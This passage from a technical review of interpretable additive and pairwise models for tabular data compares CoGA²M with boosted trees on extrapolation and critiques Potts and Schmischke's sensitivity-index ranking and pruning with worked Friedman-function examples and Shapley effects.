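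|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 0.995 | 0.904 | 0.992 | −0.275 |
| Concrete strength | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.478 |
| Laptop prices | 0.666 | −0.012 | 0.646 | −2.356 |
| Used Fiat 500s | 0.853 | 0.730 | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.611 | 0.119 | 0.824 | 0.474 |
| Computer activity (excluded) | 0.977 | −231.8 | 0.979 | −5.5 |

CoGA²M's mean advantage was 0.247 in R², but the median was only about 0.12. Laptop prices and Treasury account for 62 percent of the total. The largest advantage was on laptop prices, but both models' listed R² in the region was below zero, meaning neither beat a constant prediction. Under the stated rules, this dataset should not have been in the comparison. Without it, the mean falls to 0.158.

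The exclusions matter even more. Dimitriadis and colleagues dropped tables if both models had an R² below zero in the region, above 0.9 in the region, or below 0.5 on the ordinary split. Each rule makes some sense, but together they removed 18 tables, and LightGBM lost less on 12 of them. Over all 40 tables, CoGA²M lost less on 24 and LightGBM on 16. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 27 percent of the time.

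On two of the excluded tables, which contain data on computer activity, CoGA²M's R² in the cut-out region was −111 and −232. An R² of −232 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 standard deviations, compared with about 2.5 for LightGBM. Including either table would turn CoGA²M's mean advantage into a large disadvantage. The splines often predicted better than the trees in cut-out regions, but they sometimes did far worse. Someone who fears one disastrous prediction more than many mediocre ones might reasonably prefer the trees.

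### Why trees struggle outside the data

The six invented houses that illustrated boosting also show how an additive model can help. Suppose the training data lack house F, the large new one, which is worth 360 thousand. The other five include a large old house worth 280 thousand. Among the small and medium houses, new ones cost 40 and 60 thousand more than old ones, or 50 on average. An additive model therefore predicts 280 + 50 = 330 for house F. A decision tree that keeps splitting on whatever reduces the error most puts F in a group with the large old house and predicts 280.

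The additive model has data on large houses and on new houses, and it assumes the two effects add up. Dimitriadis and colleagues make the same argument more generally. A hole in high-dimensional data usually disappears when we look at only one or two attributes at a time, because other rows have the same values of those attributes. But the additive assumption can be wrong. CoGA²M lost more than LightGBM on the Fiat 500 data, where TabDistill had found a useful three-way interaction, and on the simulated robot arm, where CoGA²M was already well behind on the random split.

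This advantage doesn't require splines. An EBM would also predict 330 for house F if it had no surface for floor area and age. CoGA²M differs from LightGBM in being both additive and smooth, so we can't tell from the comparison which property helped. Billa and colleagues provide limited evidence from a test that held out one quarter of the target's range at a time. EBM, which has step-shaped curves, stayed among the top methods, while smooth polynomials and single decision trees fell in the ranking. This suggests that smoothness alone is not enough.

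Smoothness matters more when an attribute or the target goes beyond its range in the training data. A tree's prediction is constant past its last cut. A random forest averages training targets, so it cannot predict above the largest one. Boosted trees can, because they add up corrections, but they don't continue a trend. Neither does an EBM, because each of its curves is flat beyond the last bin.

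In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation on 100 tables of numbers generated by programs based on school maths problems. They trained models on 102 rows with the lowest answers and tested them on the rows with the highest. LightGBM had a median R² of −3.35, which is worse than predicting the largest training answer every time. The foundation model TabPFN reached 0.76, and a quadratic polynomial reached 0.94.

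A quadratic polynomial is a low-order interaction model because it contains only single attributes, their squares and products of two. Noise-free data helped it here, as did using only the original quantities, while LightGBM and TabPFN also received dozens of derived columns. But a pair model can follow a trend closely and still miss the calculation behind it. After rounding, the polynomial got just 38 percent of the answers exactly right, compared with 76 percent for symbolic regression, which could recover the full formula.

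### Columns with many categories

Dimitriadis and colleagues left categories out of the cut-out test, partly because splines handle them awkwardly. By default, TALENT replaces the categories in a column with evenly spaced numbers between −1 and 1. If the column lists 200 towns, a spline treats towns with neighbouring numbers as similar, even if the order is arbitrary. With at most 64 knots, it also can't give each town its own value, whereas a tree can isolate any town with two cuts.

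The usual alternative is a separate yes-or-no column for each category, but this creates many more pairs. Ten numerical attributes and one attribute with 50 categories make 55 pairs. Converting the categories gives 60 columns and 1,770 pairs. Dimitriadis and colleagues tried this encoding and ran into computing limits. They expect a better encoding would improve CoGA²M's results on tables with many categories.

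An EBM avoids the encoding problem by storing one value per category, but its surfaces can still have too little data. A surface for two attributes with 50 and 20 categories has 1,000 cells. With 5,000 rows, the average cell has five, and many cells will have none. A black box has the same rows but can group similar categories instead of estimating every cell separately. This probably widens the gap, but none of these three studies measured by how much.

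### Pixels and words

*InstaSHAP* (2025) repeats the common view that terms of order one and two are often sufficient for tabular data. They may not be sufficient for images. Owen and Hoyt studied a digit-recognising network whose output probabilities had mean interaction orders between 2.9 and 4.2 when they drew each pixel's values from images of the digit in question, and often much higher otherwise. The mean orders were two or less for the scores before the network's last step, which exponentiates the scores, turning sums into products, and scales the results into probabilities.

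To deal with the dependence between pixels, *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) proposes describing each image through uncorrelated combinations of pixels. The measured interaction order then refers to these combinations, each of which can draw on the whole image. A low order therefore would not mean that a sum of single-pixel curves could recognise images.

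The digits are an easy case because they are already centred and scaled to the same size, so a given pixel plays roughly the same role in every image. In ordinary photographs, a pixel's role depends on where the object is. Moving a cat slightly to the left changes many pixels but not the correct label. A curve for one pixel has to average over every position the cat could be in, and a model has to consider many pixels jointly to recognise an ear wherever it appears.

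A low-order model of single pixels would be less accurate than a black box and still hard to read. Even a small image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels. More importantly, no expert could judge whether the curve for pixel 300 looks right, the way a doctor could judge the asthma curve in the pneumonia model.

Words have a similar problem, because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. One remedy is to use phrases as attributes. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022) describes Aug-GAM, which adds up contributions from short phrases and uses a language model during training to set each phrase's contribution. A three-word phrase can capture an interaction among its words and still be read as a single item. Aug-GAM was considerably more accurate than the other interpretable models on three of four data sets, but a fine-tuned version of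 BERT, an early language model, was 4 to 6 percent more accurate than Aug-GAM. Today's language models are far stronger than BERT.

Some tables have an image in every row, such as a listing of flats with photographs. *Neural Additive Image Model* (2024) keeps the additive form for such data by treating the whole image as one attribute alongside the ordinary columns. The ordinary columns still have their own curves, so a reader can check the effect of floor area, but the photograph's effect can't be plotted as a simple curve.

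## How do sensitivity indices rank attributes, and does the ranking improve the model?

A pair model of a table with 40 attributes can have 820 plots, so an analyst needs some way to tell which ones matter. Sensitivity indices measure how much of a model's variance each term accounts for. In 2021, Potts and Schmischke used them to rank attributes and then delete the attributes and terms that seemed unimportant. The deletions greatly reduced the error on simulated data, but the evidence that they help on real data is much weaker.

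### Two indices for one attribute

For a function f, let S_u be the sensitivity index of the term that depends on the set of attributes u. The total index of attribute i, T_i, is the sum of the indices of all the terms that contain i. In the product x₁x₂ with inputs between 0 and 1, each input has a total index of 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7. The totals add up to more than 1 because both include the pair's index, 1/7. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) calls the total index the upper Sobol' index. The lower, or closed, index of a set of attributes is the sum of the indices of the terms that use only attributes in the set.

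When the attributes are independent, the total index T_i measures how much accuracy a model loses without attribute i. Such a model can reproduce every term of f except those containing the attribute, so its lowest possible mean squared error is T_i times the variance of f. If T_i is close to zero, an analyst can delete the attribute with little loss. A small index for the attribute's own curve doesn't justify deleting it, because the attribute may still matter through interactions.

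### The indices of a known function

Researchers often test regression methods on three functions that bear the name of the statistician Jerome Friedman. Friedman 1 is

f = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅.

The table given to the model has ten attributes, all independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but x₆ to x₁₀ have no effect. A good ranking should put those five last.

The term 10x₄ has variance 100/12, the term 5x₅ has 25/12, and the squared term has 400 × (1/80 − 1/144) = 20/9. The sine term has a total variance of 11.19, found by numerical integration. Averaging it over x₂ with x₁ held fixed gives 10(1 − cos πx₁)/(πx₁), which has a variance of 4.70. By symmetry, x₂ also accounts for 4.70, which leaves 1.79 for the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

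| Term | Variance | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 4.70 | 19.7% |
| x₂ alone | 4.70 | 19.7% |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 1.79 | 7.5% |
| x₃ alone | 2.22 | 9.3% |
| x₄ alone | 8.33 | 35.0% |
| x₅ alone | 2.08 | 8.7% |

The total index of x₁ is 19.7 + 7.5 = 27.2 percent. Deleting x₁ would therefore add at least 6.5 to the mean squared error, and deleting x₃ would add at least 2.2. A GAM that keeps every column but has no pairwise surfaces would miss only the 1.79 of variance due to the interaction.

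### Reading the indices off a cosine model

With real data nobody knows f, so the indices have to come from a fitted model. Potts and Schmischke first rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1. They build each curve as a weighted sum of the functions √2 cos(πx), √2 cos(2πx), √2 cos(3πx) and so on. Each surface is a weighted sum of products of two such cosines, one for each attribute. Fitting then means choosing the weights c that minimise

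Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ Σ c².

The penalty works as it does for splines, except that it discourages large weights instead of bends. An iterative solver finds the weights using fast cosine transforms, which avoids storing the value of every cosine for every row.

Cosines make the indices easy to calculate. Each cosine averages to zero between 0 and 1, so a product of two cosines, one for each attribute, averages to zero over either attribute, as the functional ANOVA requires. The product of any two different functions in the set also averages to zero, so their variances add. The variance of a term is therefore the sum of its squared weights, and dividing it by the sum for the whole model gives the term's sensitivity index.

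For example, writing the term 10x₄ exactly as a sum of cosines takes infinitely many weights, but the first five are enough to match its variance to two decimal places. Those weights are −2.87, 0, −0.32, 0 and −0.11, and their squares add up to 8.33. The first cosine alone accounts for 98.6 percent of the variance.

Without this clean separation, irrelevant attributes can look important. Some related methods build the model from functions of exactly two attributes. *ANOVA-boosting for Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains that, for a target like Friedman 1, such a model has no function of x₁ alone, so it has to build the effect of x₁ from functions of x₁ and x₂, x₁ and x₆, x₁ and x₇, and so on. An analyst who counts how often each attribute appears then finds x₆ and x₇ in the model, although neither has any effect.

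### The ranking score

Potts and Schmischke don't rank attributes by the total index. They use a score of their own,

r(i) = (1/C) Σ S_u / nᵢ(|u|), summed over the terms u that contain attribute i.

Here |u| is the order of the term, nᵢ(|u|) is the number of terms of that order in the model that contain attribute i, and C makes the scores of all the attributes add up to 1. In a model with all the pairs of ten attributes, every attribute has one curve, which counts in full, and nine surfaces, which each count for a ninth.

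Because of noise, the fitted surface for an irrelevant pair rarely has exactly zero variance, so without the division, many small false indices could add up to a high score.

The drawback is that the score depends on which terms are in the model, even when the function doesn't change. The next table shows the scores calculated from the exact indices of Friedman 1, once with all 45 pairs in the model and once with only the pair that interacts.

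| Attribute | Own index | Total index | r(i), all pairs of ten attributes | r(i), only the true pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 19.7% | 27.2% | 21.8% | 25.3% |
| x₂ | 19.7% | 27.2% | 21.8% | 25.3% |
| x₃ | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| x₄ | 35.0% | 35.0% | 37.1% | 32.5% |
| x₅ | 8.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| x₆ to x₁₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing 44 empty surfaces changes no prediction, but it raises the score of x₁ from 21.8 to 25.3 percent and lowers that of x₄ from 37.1 to 32.5 percent. Potts and Schmischke describe r(i) as the percentage that each attribute adds to the variance. That can't be quite right if the percentage changes while the function does not. (Shapley effects, another way of sharing out the variance, would give x₁ half of the pair's index in both cases.)

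The attributes rank in the same order in every column here, but the order can change with the terms in the model. Suppose that two of ten attributes, A and B, matter only through their interaction, which accounts for 60 percent of the variance, and that C accounts for the other 40 percent on its own. With all pairs in the model, A and B score 12.5 percent each and C scores 75 percent. With only the true terms, A and B score 37.5 percent each and C scores 25 percent. The total indices are 60, 60 and 40 percent, so the full model ranks C above A and B when it should rank below them. The full model is the one an analyst has when deciding which attributes to remove.

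### Pruning a model of Friedman 1

Potts and Schmischke propose three ways to use the indices:

- Remove an attribute with a very low r(i) from the data altogether.
- Keep only the terms whose index exceeds a threshold, which can be different for curves and surfaces. This shortens the active set.
- Start with a low-order model, pick out the attributes with a high r(i), and add higher-order interactions among those attributes only.

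The last of these assumes that interactions tend to involve attributes that are also important on their own, as they did in the factorial experiments Li collected.

For Friedman 1, Potts and Schmischke had 200 training rows, with noise of variance 1 added to the target. They began with all ten attributes and all 45 pairs. The ranking clearly separated x₁ to x₅ from the rest, so they dropped the other five attributes and refitted the model. The new model's indices singled out the five curves and the pair of x₁ and x₂, so they removed the other nine pairs.

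| Model | Pairs | Weights to fit | Mean squared error on test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten attributes | 45 | 76 | 4.99 |
| Five attributes | 10 | 116 | 2.50 |
| Final active set | 1 | 35 | 1.36 |

The test targets contain noise too, so even a perfect model would score about 1. The excess over that minimum fell from 3.99 to 1.50 and then to 0.36.

The last step gives the cleanest evidence that pruning helps, because the two models differed only in the nine false surfaces, which had 81 weights in total. Both used five cosines per curve, nine products per surface and the same penalty. In an ordinary least-squares fit to 200 rows, noise adds at least 0.58 to the error of a model with 116 weights, but the minimum is only about 0.18 for a model with 35.

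The improvement from 4.99 to 2.50 came instead from adding detail where it was useful, which removing attributes made possible. The first model was limited to three cosines per curve and one product per surface, because ten attributes with the later models' finer settings would have needed 456 weights, more than twice the number of rows.

For the pair x₁ and x₂, the first model's surface had only one product, cos(πx₁)cos(πx₂), which carries about 0.3 percent of the pair's variance. The next two products, which combine cos(πx) for one attribute with cos(2πx) for the other, carry about 89 percent. Even with the correct active set and three cosines per curve, the error was 3.48 when the surface had one product and 1.53 when it had nine.

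So the first ranking could hardly detect the interaction. It kept x₁ and x₂ because their own curves were strong. If x₁ and x₂ had acted only through an interaction of this shape, the ranking would probably have placed them with the five useless attributes.

Later methods deal with some of these weaknesses. *ANOVA-boosting for Random Fourier Features* reports that removing all the weak terms in one step failed to identify the correct terms, because a model with so many terms estimates the variances of the lower-order ones poorly. Its algorithm prunes the highest-order terms first, then refits and moves down one order at a time. *Learning and Leveraging Anisotropy Parameters in ANOVA Approximation* (2025) estimates from the data how smooth the function is in each direction and adjusts the level of detail (the number of cosines) to match. A better fit gives better estimates of smoothness, so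 the method repeats the two steps, and the paper reports a substantial gain in accuracy. *Fast and interpretable Support Vector Classification based on the truncated ANOVA decomposition* (2024) applies the same kind of threshold to classification models.

### Did the pruned model beat the black boxes?

Potts and Schmischke computed several rankings and displayed the one whose model had the lowest error on the test rows. They chose the settings of the later models in the same way, so the errors of 4.99, 2.50 and 1.36 are somewhat too low. The bias was small, because the median error was 1.43 when they checked the final model on 100 new pairs of training and test sets. However, they seem to have kept the same active set throughout. If so, the check doesn't show how often they would have found the right attributes by ranking them on a new sample of 200 rows.

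The next table compares the medians with those of four other models. Friedman 2 and 3 have four attributes each, and the training sets again have 200 rows. A support vector machine is a black box that predicts from how similar a new row is to selected training rows.

| Mean squared error | Friedman 1 | Friedman 2 (thousands) | Friedman 3 (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 1 | 15.63 | 10 |
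| Pruned cosine model | 1.43 | 17.21 | 20.69 |
| Support vector machine | 4.36 | 18.13 | 23.15 |
| Random forest | 6.02 | 21.50 | 22.21 |
| Neural network | 9.21 | 19.61 | 18.12 |
| Linear model | 7.71 | 36.15 | 45.42 |

On Friedman 1, the pruned model's excess over the noise is 0.43 and the support vector machine's is 3.36, about eight times as much. But Potts and Schmischke copied the rival models' scores from a benchmark that David Meyer, Friedrich Leisch and Kurt Hornik published in 2003, rather than running the models themselves. That benchmark covered ten regression methods, according to R Documentation's *SVM Benchmarking Data and Consensus Relations*, but Potts and Schmischke's comparison includes only four. *Benchmarking Support Vector Machines* (Meyer, Leisch and Hornik, 2002), an earlier version of the benchmark, described the other methods as very competitive with support vector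 machines.

A stronger rival on Friedman 1 is MARS, which Friedman (1990) introduced in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*. MARS adds up hinge functions (flat on one side of a chosen point and sloping on the other) and products of them. The data determine how many terms the model has and how many attributes each term uses. Friedman designed MARS for functions that are nearly additive or have interactions among only a few attributes, and for samples of 50 to 1,000 rows, so it suits Friedman 1 with 200 rows.

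*Exercise 7.2*, a worked exercise in R, tests MARS on Friedman 1 with 200 training rows and the same amount of noise. The mean squared errors on 5,000 test rows were 1.64 for MARS, 4.14 for a neural network and 4.29 for a support vector machine. This is a single run by one person, but the support vector machine's score is close to the 4.36 in the benchmark, so the two tests seem comparable. MARS automatically dropped all five useless attributes but kept three false terms that combine x₂ and x₃.

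The large lead on Friedman 1 therefore comes more from the function than from cosines or r(i). Any method that uses only low-order terms and removes the useless ones should do well on a function made of a few low-order terms. The neural network's error of 4.14 is less than half the 9.21 in the benchmark, which also suggests that the older network was a weak baseline.

### Errors in the account of the Friedman tests

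The study gives the noise variances for the three functions as 1, 125 and 0.1, but these numbers must be standard deviations. Every model has a mean squared error below 0.05 on Friedman 3, and no model can be expected to score below the noise variance, which the study gives as 0.1 for that function. The correct variances are therefore 1, 15,625 and 0.01, which are the values in the noise row of the table.

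The study also gives two different medians for the pruned model on Friedman 3, 20.69 thousandths in the results table and 18.12 in the text. The figure in the text is probably a mistake, because it is identical to the neural network's score and lower than 19.30, the lowest error Potts and Schmischke found while choosing settings. With 20.69, the pruned model comes second to the neural network.

Friedman 3 contains interactions of every order up to four, but adding a three-way term to the pruned pair model raised the error slightly, from 19.30 to 19.63 thousandths. The added term had only one weight, so this was a very limited attempt to capture the interaction.

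The mistake about Friedman 2 is more interesting. The function is

f = √((100x₁)² + (s·x₃ − 1/(s·t))²),

where s runs from about 126 to 1,759 depending on x₂, and t runs from 1 to 11 depending on x₄. Potts and Schmischke state that at most two attributes interact, but the square root ties x₁, x₂ and x₃ together. A pair model can't represent this function exactly.

The mistake does no harm in practice. The product s·x₃ averages 471, while 100x₁ never exceeds 100 and usually has little effect on the square root. Together, the terms containing x₁ account for less than 0.2 percent of the variance, and x₄ matters even less. Using the sensitivity indices, Potts and Schmischke correctly identified x₁ and x₄ as nearly useless for prediction, although both appear in the formula. They kept only two curves and one surface, for x₂ and x₃, and the error fell from 17.37 to 16.84 thousand.

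### Five real data sets

Potts and Schmischke then applied the method to five prediction tasks and compared each result with the best score in an earlier paper. Their models used only curves and pair surfaces. Each error is the median over 100 random splits of the data.

| Task | Rows | Attributes | Terms kept | Best earlier result | Pruned cosine model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling load of buildings | 768 | 8 | 22 | 1.79 (boosted trees) | 1.49 |
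| Heating load of buildings | 768 | 8 | 28 | 0.48 (random forest) | 0.44 |
| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | 5 | 14 | 2.77% (sparse random features) | 1.61% |
| California house prices | 20,640 | 8 | 21 | 0.1145 (neural network) | 0.1090 |
| Aircraft ailerons | 13,750 | 40 | 43 | 0.0460 (neural network) | 0.0457 |

The building errors are RMSEs in the original units. The house price and aileron errors are RMSEs after rescaling the target to run from 0 to 1. The airfoil error is relative.

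The pruned model has the lowest error on all five tasks, and Potts and Schmischke conclude that it outperforms even ensemble methods such as forests and boosted trees, but the evidence for that is thin. They compared it with an ensemble only on the two building tasks, which use the same 768 buildings. The neural network results date from 2015, and the improvement on the ailerons task is 0.7 percent. Potts and Schmischke matched the proportions of training and test rows in the earlier papers, but they could not match the tuning, and they didn't run a modern boosted-tree program.

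They also don't report what any of the real-data models scored before pruning, so we can't tell how much the ranking contributed. For cooling load, they removed terms with an index below 0.002 because that gave the best result, but they don't say which rows they used to judge it. The heating-load result probably owes more to including pairwise surfaces than to the ranking. Its RMSE of 0.44 is a mean squared error of 0.19, while none of the seven models without pairs in Salvadé and Hillel's comparison got below 1.11 on heating load.

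The airfoil noise levels average about 125 decibels, so the pruned model's error of 1.61 percent is about 2.0 decibels. (The printed formula for relative error has the same sum in the numerator and denominator, so it would always equal 1. The denominator should presumably contain the squared true values.) The percentage makes the error look small because it is relative to the full noise level, but the levels vary by only about 7 decibels around their mean. In the 2026 tests by Cheon and colleagues, EBM had an error of 1.55 decibels and MJBoost 1.10. The splits were different, but the gap is large enough that the pruned model probably wouldn't be competitive today, even among pair models.

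The Californian prices are median house values for small districts in the 1990 census and range from about $15,000 to $500,000. An error of 0.109 on the rescaled target is therefore about $53,000. The standard deviation of the prices is about $115,000, so the model leaves roughly a fifth of the variance unexplained. This error isn't comparable to MJBoost's error of about $100,000, which is for individual homes around Seattle.

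The ailerons task has 40 attributes and is the only one of the five where removing some is necessary. Potts and Schmischke first fitted a model with only single-attribute curves, used cross-validation to decide how many attributes to remove, and dropped 29. They then added pairwise interactions among the remaining 11 and kept 43 terms. The resulting model matched the earlier network with 11 of the 40 attributes, which is useful when each measurement costs money. However, a ranking from single-attribute curves can't detect an attribute that matters only through interactions, so one of the 29 might have lowered the error further.

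### Where the data lie

Longitude, latitude and population rank highest for California. The high index for the surface of longitude and latitude makes sense, because together they describe a location. But median income, the attribute that correlates most strongly with price in this data set, is not in the top three.

One likely reason is the rescaling. The largest district has 35,682 residents and the average one has about 1,400. After rescaling, the average is at 0.04, and most of the interval from 0 to 1 is nearly empty. The sum of squared weights gives every part of the interval equal importance, so the index for population depends mostly on the curve's shape where there are hardly any districts. Longitude and latitude also depend strongly on each other in California, which can distort their indices.

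Potts and Schröter (2024), in *ANOVA approximation with mixed tensor product basis on scattered points*, note that sensitivity indices depend on the weight given to different parts of the range. They also let the analyst choose a different set of functions for each attribute. Half-wave cosines suit an attribute such as height, and complete waves suit a periodic one such as the time of day.

Potts and Schmischke (2021), in *Interpretable Transformed ANOVA Approximation*, had already adapted the cosines to attributes that follow a normal distribution. They subtract the mean from each attribute, divide by the standard deviation and use the functions

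√2 cos(πkΦ(x)), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The weights still give the variances directly, but the indices now put most weight near the middle of each attribute's distribution. This works as intended only if the attributes really are close to normal and independent.

### Ranking the causes of forest fires

Potts and Schmischke tested this version on 517 fires in Montesinho park in north-eastern Portugal. The model predicts the burned area from 12 attributes: the location on a grid, the month, the day of the week, four weather measurements, and four components of the Canadian index of fire danger. Most fires were small and a few were very large, so they trained on the logarithm of 1 plus the area.

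The month, the temperature and the drought code (one of the Canadian components) ranked clearly ahead of the rest. A model with only these three attributes had a mean absolute error of 12.64 hectares and an RMSE of 45.57, slightly better than any of Potts and Schmischke's models with larger groups of attributes. They conclude that these three attributes contain the most important information about the problem.

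The comparison with other models looks odd. Using the four weather attributes, the cosine model and a support vector machine had nearly the same mean absolute error (12.65 and 12.71), but their RMSEs were 45.69 and 64.7. Predicting the average area for every fire gave an RMSE of 63.7, so by this measure only the cosine model would improve on that baseline.

The other scores come from a 2007 study, and the difference is probably due to how the two studies averaged their results. Two fires, of 1,091 and 746 hectares, account for about four fifths of the squared error of the constant prediction. Suppose we split the fires into ten groups, calculate the RMSE in each and average them. If the two large fires are in different groups, those groups have RMSEs of about 152 and 106, and the other eight have about 28 each. The average is 48, although the constant prediction has not improved. An RMSE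 of 46 is therefore about what a nearly useless model would get when averaged this way.

The mean absolute error doesn't have this problem, because averaging it over equal-sized groups gives the same result as calculating it over all the fires together. By this measure, none of the models learned much. Predicting zero for every fire would give an error of 12.85 hectares, the average burned area. The three-attribute model improves on this by less than 2 percent, and Potts and Schmischke selected their settings by the error on the test rows. The penalties they chose are very strong. With λ at about 3,000 and about 465 training rows, a typical weight shrinks to roughly 13 percent of its unpenalised value.

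The method still produces a clear ranking. Sensitivity indices are shares of the variance of the model's *predictions*, so they add up to 100 percent however little of the target those predictions explain. The bars for month, temperature and drought code would look just as tall if the model had fitted mostly noise. Potts and Schmischke expect the ranking to match that of the true function only when the model is a good approximation, and this model approximates the burned area poorly.

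## When can an attribute ranking mislead?

A ranking from a model that predicts almost nothing, such as the one for forest fires, is easy to dismiss once someone checks the model's errors. A ranking from an accurate model can also mislead. The attributes may depend on one another, the score may suit a different question from the analyst's, an equally accurate model may rank the attributes differently, or variance may be a poor measure of what matters.

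### Columns that overlap

Suppose a table contains the same temperature in two columns, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The formulas 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ then give identical predictions. An analyst who treats the columns as independent would compare the squared weights and credit x₁ with 100, 50 and 74 percent of the variance, respectively. For the last formula, the squared weights add up to 34, although the predictions have a variance of 4.

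A penalty on squared weights favours the even split, and boosting with small steps comes close to it. But an even split can also distort the ranking. Suppose the model also contains 1.5z, where z is independent of temperature and has variance 1. With one temperature column, temperature accounts for 64 percent of the variance and z for 36 percent. With two, each temperature column accounts for 24 percent and z for 53 percent, so copying the column moves z into first place even though every prediction stays the same.

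Partial overlap is much more common, and it can create interactions that the function doesn't contain. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, work through the sum of two correlated normal attributes. If x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, averaging x₁ + x₂ over the rows that share a value of x₁ gives 1.5x₁, because a high x₁ tends to come with a high x₂. By symmetry, the term for x₂ is 1.5x₂. The pair term then has to be −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ for the three terms to add up to x₁ + x₂. The variances of these terms add up to 5.25, although the variance of x₁ + x₂ is only 3.

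### A decomposition for dependent attributes

In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker proposed a generalized functional ANOVA for this situation. He warned that the usual diagnostics can overemphasize a function's behavior where data are scarce. His version weights each combination of values by how often it occurs. It also requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its own attributes, instead of requiring it to average to zero over each attribute separately. A surface for x₁ and x₂ therefore can't contain anything that a curve for x₁ or x₂ could have explained.

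Under this rule, x₁ + x₂ splits into x₁ and x₂, with no pair term. For independent attributes, the result is the ordinary functional ANOVA. With dependent attributes, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, note, it generally gives less variance to the higher orders. The product x₁x₂ is a good example. If both attributes are standard normal and independent, the pair term holds all the variance. If their correlation is 0.5, the decomposition becomes

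x₁x₂ = 0.5 + 0.4(x₁² − 1) + 0.4(x₂² − 1) + pair term,

and the two curves together account for 64 percent of the variance. Both attributes now tend to be large in the same rows, so a U-shaped curve for each can predict much of the product.

In a fitted model, an interaction surface may still contain part of an attribute's own effect. An analyst can move that part into that attribute's curve without changing any prediction. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) calls this step purification and reports that EBM did not include it. Without purification, an index for a surface can overstate the interaction.

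Terms for different attributes can still be correlated with each other, so their variances may not add up to the total variance. The usual remedy is to add each term's variance to its covariances with the other terms, then divide the sum by the total variance. For x₁ + x₂ with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, each attribute gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

Owen and Prieur object that an attribute's importance can be negative, because the covariance part can be negative. Take x₁ + 3x₂, where the two attributes have equal variances and a correlation of −0.5. x₁ gets 14 percent from its own variance and −21 percent from the covariance, for a total of −7 percent, while x₂ scores 107 percent. An attribute with no effect would score zero and rank above x₁, although the best model without x₁ leaves 11 percent of the variance unexplained.

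The decomposition also needs data with enough variety. It can't separate identical columns, and it has problems when some combinations of values never occur. For example, if one column records whether a patient is male and another records whether the patient is pregnant, no patient is both, so the data can't show what a pair term would add for that combination.

### Testing the method on correlated data

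Potts and Weidensager turned Hooker's rule into a fitting method in *ANOVA-boosting for Random Fourier Features*. They build each curve and surface from waves with random frequencies. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty that grows when a term overlaps with terms that use only some of its attributes. Because the overlap is measured on the training rows, the analyst doesn't need to know the distribution of the attributes. The algorithm then prunes the weak terms, starting with those of the highest order.

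The main test used nine normal attributes, 500 rows and the function

f = 30 sin(0.1πx₁x₂) + 5(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅.

The paper prints the first two coefficients as 10 and 20, but the exact indices it lists fit 30 and 5. In the hardest version, the useless attribute x₆ had a correlation of −0.8 with x₅ and 0.4 with x₄, so a model could easily attribute some of x₅'s effect to x₆. The method still gave noticeable indices only to terms made from x₁ to x₅. It also found separate curves for x₁ and x₂, which the sine term produces only when those two attributes are correlated.

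Potts and Weidensager also tested whether choosing terms this way improves predictions. On Friedman 1, with ten dependent attributes and 200 rows, they compared an existing random-wave method with and without the selection step. Selection reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 6 to 26, depending on the kind of dependence. These results are impressive, but the functions tested have few terms, and errors as low as 0.01 imply that the targets had little or no noise. They leave the effect of noise to future work, although noise is what makes useless terms look useful in most real tables.

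### Who gets the credit for an interaction?

Even with independent attributes, an interaction belongs to two attributes at once, and there are several reasonable ways to divide it. In 2014 Art Owen applied the Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The resulting score, the Shapley effect, comes from adding the attributes to a model one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one adds to the explained variance. For independent attributes, this is the same as splitting each term's variance equally among its attributes:

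φᵢ = Σ S_u / |u|, summed over the terms u that contain attribute i.

In Friedman 1, x₁ gets its own 19.7 percent plus half of the 7.5 percent for its interaction with x₂. The next table compares this score with the others, both for Friedman 1 and for the earlier example, in which A and B matter only through an interaction worth 60 percent of the variance and C accounts for the other 40 percent on its own.

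| Score | x₁ in Friedman 1 | x₄ in Friedman 1 | A or B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own index | 19.7% | 35.0% | 0% | 40% | How much can the attribute explain alone? |
| Shapley effect | 23.5% | 35.0% | 30% | 40% | What is its share if all shares must add up to 100%? |
| Total index | 27.2% | 35.0% | 60% | 40% | How much is lost without it? |
| r(i), all pairs | 21.8% | 37.1% | 12.5% | 75% | Which attributes stand out in a noisy first model? |
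| r(i), true terms only | 25.3% | 32.5% | 37.5% | 25% | The same, after pruning |

Whether A or C ranks higher depends on the score. An analyst who wants to delete an attribute should use the total index, because deleting A removes the whole interaction and so loses more than deleting C. *Sobol’ Indices* (Owen, 2016) describes the total index as the most damage an adversary could do by controlling the attribute. But the total indices of A, B and C add up to 160 percent, so they can't serve as shares. If three teams supplied the three attributes and had to divide a payment, it would be better to use the Shapley effects, which would give C's team the most.

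The case for the Shapley effect is that only one rule satisfies four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole.
- Attributes that always contribute equally get equal shares.
- An attribute that never adds anything gets nothing.
- The shares for two separate payments can be added together.

These conditions suit dividing credit, but they don't make the Shapley effect the right guide for deciding which measurement to stop collecting. r(i) has a weaker justification than either alternative. It can help screen a noisy model, but it doesn't measure a fixed property of the function, since deleting empty terms changes the score.

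### Credit for an attribute the model ignores

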